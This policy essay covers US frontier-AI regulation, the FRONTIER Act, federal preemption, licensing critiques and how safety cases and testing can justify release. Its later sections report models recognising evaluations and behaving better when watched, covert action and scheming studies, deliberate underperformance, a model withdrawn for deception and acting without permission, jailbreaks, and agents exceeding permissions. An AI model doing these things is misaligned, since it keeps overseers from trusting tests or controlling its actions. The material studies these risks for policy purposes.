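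The FRONTIER Act addresses part of the objection. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks. A licensed verifier would then judge whether a very large developer's framework and other precautions were adequate. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that this is better than writing detailed technical standards into law, because the verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes.

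Under the bill, an organisation applying for a verifier's licence must submit its proposed tests and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if advances in technology make the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier also loses its licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This last rule gives verifiers a strong reason to look for faults. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, which would make their reports less useful.

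The standard that verifiers must apply could allow a considerable risk of catastrophe. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is essentially Hinton's test of whether a model does more good than harm. If a model is expected to bring $500 billion of benefits in a year and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $100 billion, so the model could pass. Yet its risk would be 1,000 times what a limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow. Companies are also likely to have much better evidence about the benefits than anyone has about the risk.

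OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third parties to assess developers' work. Its support suggests that companies think they could accept the requirement, which helps the bill's chances but is little evidence of how much the audits would reduce risk.

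The main reply to the coalition's objection is that legislators can start with disclosure and tighten the rules as methods improve. California's experience gives this some support. SB 53 left out the third-party audits that were in SB 1047. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said audits could return under the next governor. The current governor signed the two auditor laws seven months later, and his November recommendations would require independent verification.

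Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. Colorado's law was not specific to frontier models, but the change shows that legislators can loosen AI rules as well as tighten them.

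Details of the laws can also make them harder to tighten. Early drafts of SB 53 let California's attorney general update its definitions directly. In the final version, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a state department can only recommend changes for the legislature to adopt. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, that model could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

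California's recent tightening also seems to have come more from alarm than from better methods. Newsom's September order and the recommendations that followed came after the hacking incidents, and neither depended on a new way of measuring safety. So tightening may well happen, but perhaps only after something has gone wrong.

### When the government could stop a model

An approach that lets companies proceed by default needs a reliable way to stop them. SB 53 gives California no power to stop a model. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

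The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days, and a final one, which would expire after 90. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

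If the Secretary used both orders in turn, the government would have about four and a half months to investigate. When the final order expired, the government could renew it only with a new finding. A model could therefore go back into use if investigators had found nothing new, even if it was still poorly understood.

When the Secretary could act also depends on how courts read "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. On a broad reading, the Secretary could act as soon as a model had a dangerous ability and weak safeguards, but on a narrow reading, only once someone was about to use that ability. The broad reading would make the power much more useful against irreversible harms, but it would also let an official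 stop a commercial product based on a contestable forecast.

Anthropic has drafted a more cautious federal bill, which would let the government block a model only on narrow grounds and with a court order. A judge is less likely than a minister to stop a model for political reasons, but the government would have to gather persuasive evidence, possibly within days, before it could act.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for any such power. The FRONTIER Act counts releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification, so the developer must publish a new report by the time it releases them. An order from the Secretary would have to come before the release to be of any use.

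### Whether federal law should override state law

The promise to tighten rules later can be kept only if some legislature remains free to tighten them. Most American rules so far are state laws, and the technology industry wants Congress to replace them with one national standard.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. An earlier draft of the federal framework, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, limited its override of state law to three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

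Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies working nationwide need consistent rules. His example in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, is online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He also says inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

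These arguments are stronger for AI laws in general than for the frontier laws. The main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the two laws use the same computing threshold. But California allows 15 days to report an ordinary critical incident, while New York allows 72 hours. A company that always reported within 72 hours would meet both deadlines. The case for one standard would be stronger if several states introduced prior approval with different pass marks.

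Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposes a broad federal override of state laws. He said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His own bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the measure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

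The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. EPIC argues that neither the President nor the Commission has this power. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

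Congress may now move towards the states' position. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set minimum requirements and let more protective state laws stand. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new ones, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when any version will have to start again as a new bill.

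The choice between the two versions would immediately affect California. The July text would forbid states to impose new obligations like the compulsory verification in Newsom's November recommendations. Trahan's revision would let California require it, as long as the state's rules were more protective than the federal ones.

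## The case against a mandate

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that powerful models carry real risks, but argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that compulsory government review would do little for security and would damage innovation and competition. He would rather let companies police themselves, since they know their models best and have reputations to protect. Courts would make them pay for the harm they cause, and industry standards would develop from those cases.

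### Harm depends on use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but they reject treating it as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it.

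Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. A laboratory produces a new capability, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations slowly adapt to them. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that AI's effects depend more on the later stages than on capability. If so, society has time to respond, and testing the model alone misses most of what determines whether it does harm.

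A request to find flaws in a bank's software looks the same whether it comes from the bank's security team or from a thief, so a developer can't make a model refuse the thief without also denying the bank a useful tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be downstream of the model. For example, the bank can repair its software, watch for odd logins and delay large transfers. These measures also work against a thief who uses a foreign or open-weight model, which a national licensing rule may not reach.

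They call this general approach resilience. The blogger oliviahelens writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that they also warn against drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because such measures would do harm if AI proved to be a normal technology. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

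The best-documented example of the downstream argument is biological weapons. In 2023, MIT researchers reported that chatbots had, within an hour, suggested four possible pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training and explained how to obtain them. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford analysis by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, found substantially similar information on Wikipedia. It suggests that investigating laboratories outside the industry's DNA-screening consortium might do more to prevent an attack than restricting language models. That seems a good reason to regulate the laboratories, but it is a weak reason not to restrict the models of 2026, because the comparison used chatbots from 2023.

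Downstream defences can also depend on developers' decisions. When Anthropic discovered in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws across the economy, it withheld the model from the public and gave selected companies access so they could strengthen their defences. Lyons fairly cites this as self-policing at its best, but the defenders got their head start because Anthropic controlled the release.

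The argument is weakest when AI causes harm without anyone misusing it. In 2026, AI agents attacked outside websites while their developers were testing them, before any customer had used them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that a technology's effects can arrive gradually without the technology being normal. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice depends on their prediction that AI will stay normal, and a government unsure of that prediction needs policies that work tolerably well whether or not it is right. Better defences at banks and laboratories meet that standard. A licence for frontier models meets it only if it would impose little burden in a world where AI stays normal, and the next argument is a reason to doubt that.

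### The cost of complying

Established companies can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than start-ups. If a safety demonstration cost $50 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue, and a company with $100 million would spend half. Lyons notes that economists were less surprised than most when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons does not doubt that Altman was sincere, but argues that a company can sincerely favour a rule that also keeps its competitors out.

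The drug industry shows how high the barrier can get. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to the American market at $985 million.

Most current proposals address this by exempting small firms. The main duties in California and New York apply only above $500 million in revenue, so the start-up in the example would owe nothing. A company just over the line would still spend 10% of its revenue on the demonstration, though phasing in the duties could ease that burden. However, the broader the exemption, the more safety depends on newcomers not being dangerous. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, and that small models keep catching up with larger ones, so limits based on users or computing power may leave out models that regulators ought to examine.

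Exemptions are less helpful to open-weight developers whose models are large enough to be covered. These developers cannot monitor or switch off the copies that other people run, so they may be unable to make an acceptable safety case. Guha and colleagues think losing open-weight models would be harmful because outsiders find faults that a company's own staff miss. They cite OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously scans open-source software and has found more than 30,000 problems.

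The comparison with software is limited, because openness helps most with faults that hurt the user and much less with dangerous abilities that the user wants. Someone with a faulty web browser will install the repair, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep the old copy.

Approval also takes time. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) contrasts AI development, which companies often measure in months, with safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. If a five-year review of the first ChatGPT had begun when it was released in November 2022, it would still have almost a year to run. Opponents add that delay would reduce growth and help China.

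An AI regulator need not be that slow, and the American AI Security Act would allow at most sixty days. But faster reviews can rely on weaker evidence. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time for drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and that by 2018 it was about ten months for standard drugs. Researchers found that the agency may have become faster by accepting weaker evidence.

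### Official discretion and the Fable episode

A regulator that can keep a product off the market can also use that power against a company it dislikes. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if the White House vetted models before release, it could extract concessions from developers, who would earn nothing from a model until officials agreed. Those concessions might serve the public at first and later restrict speech.

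Opponents got an example on 12 June 2026, when, according to *Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026), the US government forced Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was responding to a claimed jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, explains that officials used export controls, which also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce such a rule without shutting the models down.

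Another private company had raised the jailbreak claim. According to Londoño, the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. But Anthropic said officials had earlier helped test the model and assured the company that it was safe. Fable returned with tighter safeguards after weeks of private negotiation. Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Londoño complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

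The government acted when no law required approval and its testing programme was formally voluntary, so the episode counts against unchecked discretion more than against a mandate. Londoño partly accepts this. He calls an FDA-style process "deeply flawed", but thinks it would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass a statute with clear limits, covering only significant risks.

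Two critiques from very different political positions, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), describe the voluntary programme as involuntary licensing in practice. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blames the lack of regulation. With no statute to set thresholds, officials improvised, and companies that wanted good relations with them had little choice but to comply.

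Courts could restrain a licensing agency better than they restrain informal pressure. If an agency refused a licence, the developer could challenge that formal decision as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. If a court treated the model as partly speech, the developer might also invoke the constitutional rule against prior restraint, under which the government generally can't require permission before someone speaks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the Constitution significantly limits government action in this area, and examines model licensing among the proposals at legal risk.

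This check is slow, though. By the time a company wins in court, perhaps after a year, its model may be obsolete, and a company that sells to the government may not want to sue it. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, which was the government's ground for acting against Fable. A statute could require reasons within days and a fast hearing, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders. That would reduce the danger of political misuse but not eliminate it, and supporters of prior approval should count the remaining danger against their proposal.

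### False assurance

A certificate may lead people to trust a model more than the evidence warrants. Lyons borrows an argument from his colleague Bronwyn Howell, who distinguishes risk, where people can estimate probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Researchers can measure a drug's dangers in trials because its chemical structure is fixed, but a language model responds to a nearly infinite range of inputs. Developers with full access to their models still cannot eliminate hallucinations (confident false statements), so Lyons doubts that a government could certify a model as safe.

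A safety demonstration concerns a stated level of risk in a stated setting, so a model that sometimes invents a book title could still meet a limit on helping with pathogens. The objection that officials may not know which dangers to test for is harder to answer.

But the same uncertainty undermines Lyons's alternative, because in-house testing is also a poor basis for self-policing if developers can't predict how their models will fail. Bengio would treat the uncertainty as a reason to withhold the model, while Lyons would release it and learn from the harm that follows. Lyons's approach is sensible only when the harm is small enough to learn from.

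Private assurances can mislead at least as badly. Guha and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, announced that its product had passed a civil rights audit. The company appears to have severely limited what the auditors examined. It also required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the audit, whereas a public regulator can publish what it tested.

An approval rule aimed at release could also focus attention on the wrong stage. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would not address those risks and would lengthen the period in which only the company could examine the model. This objection is strong against a release licence but much weaker against a rule that also covers training.

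### Whether licensing is feasible

In the Stanford analysis, Guha and colleagues judge four kinds of AI rule by the same four criteria. A rule is technically feasible if engineers agree on methods for doing what it requires, and institutionally feasible if the government has the staff and powers to run it. The other two criteria are whether the rule would reduce the harm it targets and whether it would conflict with other goals.

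| Kind of rule | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty | Conflict with other goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies may be unable to collect the information | Agencies need experts to choose and verify it | Burdens may fall unevenly on companies |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Too many models, evasion, overlapping agencies | May hinder independent research |
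| Licensing | Pass marks are hard to set without knowing the use | Agencies must approve, monitor and revoke with scarce staff | May entrench incumbents and restrict open models |
| Auditing | Uniform criteria are hard to find | Auditors may lack independence and access | Costs may weigh most on small firms |

The analysis concludes that several obstacles may make it "nearly impossible" for licensing to reduce the risks of general-purpose models. A regulator can crash-test a car because it knows roughly how cars crash, but developers train a general-purpose model for no particular task, so it is harder to know which failures to test for. Companies also update models often, so the regulator must decide which changes need a new licence. Regulators may also struggle to hire experts, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went to work in government.

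The FDA is a partial counterexample. By October 2022 it had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI, and it has begun letting manufacturers include planned updates in the original approval. Guha and colleagues consider this experience useful but doubt that the FDA's methods and timetable would suit frontier models, whose uses are much harder to list in advance.

Some of their objections have weakened since 2023. They feared that the number of models needing a licence would overwhelm the agency, but the main American laws and bills now cover only a handful of companies. The British committee's proposal to reassess a system after a material change is a rough answer to the problem of updates. There is still no agreed pass mark, and scope is still difficult to set because a broad rule swamps the regulator while a narrow one may miss a small but capable model.

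The analysis is a case against licensing, and only partly against mandates. It recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents, which could include compulsory reports. It also recommends third-party audits under an oversight board like the one that supervises American accounting firms. These recommendations are closer to California's approach than to Lyons's.

### The voluntary alternative in December 2026

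On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments that Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

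The Accord has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties or technical standards and puts no agency in charge. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The text supports her claim, since the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what they are intended to do. SB 53 has the same weakness.

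By early December the companies had mostly agreed on dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies settle the minimum standards. Still, the dates make the promises easier to check, and by February outsiders should be able to see which companies have kept them.

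The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Competitors that agree to take precautions can appear to be colluding, a problem they would largely avoid if a statute required the same precautions.

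The government runs voluntary testing alongside the Accord. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the administration restructured the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as it moved its focus from safety to security. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner reports that CAISI has agreements with most frontier developers to test models before launch, and presents it as an early warning system that makes licensing unnecessary.

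The public can learn little about what the wider testing programme finds. Under the June executive order, security agencies are to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). In August officials went through the terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI but reportedly declined to publish them (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Secrecy about how to attack computer systems is reasonable, but the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases show that restrictions can follow testing without giving other developers a standard to work towards.

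Voluntary restraint has sometimes been real and expensive. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, and OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns the day before the Accord. Lyons expects lawsuits to strengthen such restraint, which they may do for ordinary harms. The threat of a lawsuit is much weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a twentieth of their losses.

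A company can also withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes a burden. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to deploy models that showed potential for catastrophic misuse. Guha and colleagues quote the company comparing its approach to the testing that carmakers and aircraft makers use to "rigorously demonstrate the safety of a product" before sale. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

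Anthropic withheld Mythos two months after that change, so it had not given up on caution. But under the new policy, the company is least likely to pause when its rivals are close behind, which is also when it has the least time to make a model safe. A law could require the same pause of every developer it covers, and Anthropic could not have repealed it.

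## What present methods can show about a frontier model

Critics object that mandatory safety demonstrations would amount to a ban, and that nobody can set a pass mark. The strength of both objections depends on what developers could show if they tried. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave an early, detailed answer for advanced AI. They complained that earlier proposals had asked developers for evidence of safety without explaining what that evidence should look like.

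One method for demonstrating safety adapts an approach that six British industries already used. The developer describes everything it plans to deploy, including the monitoring software and the staff who review alerts, and the setting in which all of it will run. It then replaces the vague claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with a list of specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. After defending its assumptions about the setting, the developer divides the deployment into smaller parts and argues that each part is very unlikely to cause any of those outcomes by itself. Finally, it considers how the parts could cause harm together.

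Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby, in jail, or honest. The corresponding arguments about AI are inability (the model can't do the harm), control (safeguards prevent it) and trustworthiness (the model could do it but won't). They add a fourth argument, deference, in which a credible AI adviser vouches for the system. They expect developers to rely on inability first and to need the other arguments as models become more capable.

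They also rated sixteen examples of these arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how strong the evidence could be, and whether they would still work for very capable systems. No example got full marks on all three. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from safety assurance, think the foundations of AI safety cases need rethinking. They work through a case about weapons and a model that only appears to share its developer's aims.

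### A safety case for one risk

Suppose a developer wants to show that nobody without laboratory training could use its new model to make a biological weapon during six months of public service. To argue from inability, following Clymer and colleagues' outline, it would have to defend six claims:

1. A red team (experts who play the attacker) has listed the ways a novice could use the model to make a weapon.
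2. For each of these, the red team has a harmless proxy task that any model able to help would pass, such as answering questions about a related procedure.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer trains it on worked solutions.
4. That training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will not gain the ability during the six months, either by learning from use or because someone modifies it.
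6. The red team is about as good at finding ways to misuse the model as the people who will actually try. This is the weakest step.

If a reviewer were 95% sure of each of the six claims, and the doubts were unrelated, they would be only about 74% sure that all six were true. The remaining 26% is far too much doubt to support a limit like 1 in 100,000. It is not the chance of an attack, because the argument can fail without anyone making a weapon.

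Only the third claim is a direct measurement. The developer trains the model on worked solutions because a model can fail a task for reasons other than inability, such as a badly written prompt or deliberate underperformance. If the model still fails after this training, it probably can't do the task. The fourth claim is that this inference is reliable, but Clymer and colleagues report that researchers do not understand its assumptions well. For example, there might be too few worked solutions, or the model might be able to succeed by a method none of them shows.

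The sixth claim is the weakest because it covers methods the red team has not thought of. Users regularly get more out of a model by prompting it better or connecting it to other software, and no team can test a technique that nobody has invented. A developer can partly make up for this by showing a margin of safety, meaning that the model also fails much easier versions of the task. GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, had a very large margin.

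When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began its research on safety cases, it considered capability evaluations sufficient for some severe risks, such as irreversible loss of control, because the models of the time were too weak to pose them. That margin is now much smaller for the best models. In November 2026, AISI warned the Prime Minister about systems too powerful for that argument to apply.

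Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report it published with the models in June 2026, shows how much an inability argument can still establish. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. But it conceded that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the safety case for those attackers has to rest on control rather than inability.

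In a control version of the example, the developer accepts that the model might be able to help a novice and argues that filters, monitoring and account bans would stop it from doing so. The red team then attacks those safeguards. It has some advantages over real attackers because it knows how the safeguards work and can try again without losing its account. This makes the sixth claim easier to defend. But the developer also has to show that nobody can steal the weights, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

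### Three million clean tests

A developer might hope to avoid this chain of argument by testing the finished system until everyone is satisfied. The calculation behind the 300 clean attempts in the earlier pathogen example gives a general rule for how many tests that would take. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* clean tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

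To show a failure rate below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 million. A system that only just met the limit would still fail about once a day if it were used a million times a day.

Three million tests would be cheap to run if each were a short question. If each were an eight-hour job for an AI agent, they would take 24 million hours, or 100 days on 10,000 copies of the model running at once. At ten minutes per result, an expert would need 250 years of full-time work to check them all. In practice the developer would have another AI model do the grading, and a grader that missed half the failures would double the number of tests needed.

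Software engineers reached this limit long before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered requirements as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, showing a failure rate that low would take about 340,000 years of failure-free testing on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand.

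They also rejected the obvious solution of running several versions of a program and relying on the others when one fails. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 uses, and fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion uses. But experiments had found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. If one input in 100,000 makes all three fail, the combined system fails 10,000 times as often as calculated. A developer that uses two AI monitors to watch an AI agent has the same problem, especially if it trained all three on similar data.

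Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that an observer who starts with no strong opinion about a program and watches it run for a year without failing should give it only about an even chance of running another year without failing. Any greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how engineers built the program, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could show that a program meets the strictest reliability requirements.

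Regulators approve aircraft software partly on evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked each part. AI developers have much less of this evidence because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from written instructions that someone can inspect. Some researchers hope to fill this gap by designing AI systems with mathematical guarantees. For today's models, Anthropic has said that a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, and it treats a limit on the probability of catastrophe as the ideal.

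### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/*n* calculation works only if the tests are like a random sample of real uses. Hostile users break that assumption because they search for inputs that make the model fail. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. Three million random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online. The failure rate then depends on how hard people look as well as on the model. Clymer and colleagues point out that all the users of a popular model can together put far more effort into finding such prompts than its evaluators did.

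The system may also encounter new conditions after release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, changed the training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the kind and length of tasks models do in real use, and found that improving the model's results on the new tests also made it safer in practice. This is the company's own account, but it had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

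The episode supports both sides of the policy dispute. OpenAI found the failures by using the model, as supporters of release under observation would expect. But it found them during use by its own staff, when it could cut off access at once, so it could have used the same evidence in a safety demonstration required before public release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, finds that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a system will perform or what risks it will pose in real use. It also finds that models now more often distinguish tests from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio chaired the report, so it is not independent support for his position, though OpenAI's experience also supports that position.

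In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues, including the head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, measured evaluation awareness directly. They gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models are now more than a year old, so their scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

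A model's ability to recognise a test matters for a safety case only if it changes the model's behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI found such a change in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a restriction or withholding relevant information from the user. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned about being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert action became less likely if the models were aware of a test and more likely if they were unaware of one.

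So some of the thirtyfold improvement may have come from the model getting better at noticing tests rather than becoming more honest, and the size of the improvement is not enough to tell how much. Even taken at face value, 0.4% is 400 times the failure rate that Bengio's 99.999% would allow. But the evaluations put models in situations chosen to tempt them, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

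Evaluation awareness also reduces how much evidence clean tests provide. If a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does, 300,000 clean tests give only as much information as 3,000. The developer could correct for this if it knew which tests the model had recognised. The model's written reasoning gives some indication, but the model may recognise a test without writing that down. The tests it fails to recognise may also be unusual in other ways, which would make them a poor sample of real use.

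A bad result is much easier to interpret, because misbehavior in a test proves that the model can misbehave. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Present methods are therefore better at justifying a refusal than an approval, which suits a regulator that only wants to stop clearly bad models but not one that has to certify good ones.

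### Running out of harder tests

An inability argument depends on tasks that the model fails, and fewer such tasks remain. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached "at least" 16 hours. Evaluators can't tell from such a result whether a model can manage two-day tasks or two-week tasks, and the two cases might need very different safeguards.

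METR can write longer tasks, but they are slow to produce. Someone has to design a task that should take a skilled person a month, have people do it to measure how long it actually takes, and find a reliable way to grade the result. Meanwhile, a developer whose model completes nearly everything in the test suite can't claim a margin of safety, because the developer doesn't know how far the model's ability extends beyond the longest tasks.

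Some dangers never had mature tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three "tracked" kinds of capability for which the company said it had mature evaluations: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company was still researching others, including long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, and undermining safeguards. To be tracked, a risk must be measurable, among other conditions, and OpenAI attached its commitments about safeguards to the tracked kinds. A severe risk could therefore stay outside those commitments because the science was immature, although the choice is understandable, since a company can't enforce a limit it can't measure. Many of the incidents of 2026 involved agents that exceeded their permissions or got around restrictions, which is closer to the capabilities OpenAI was still researching than to the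 tracked ones.

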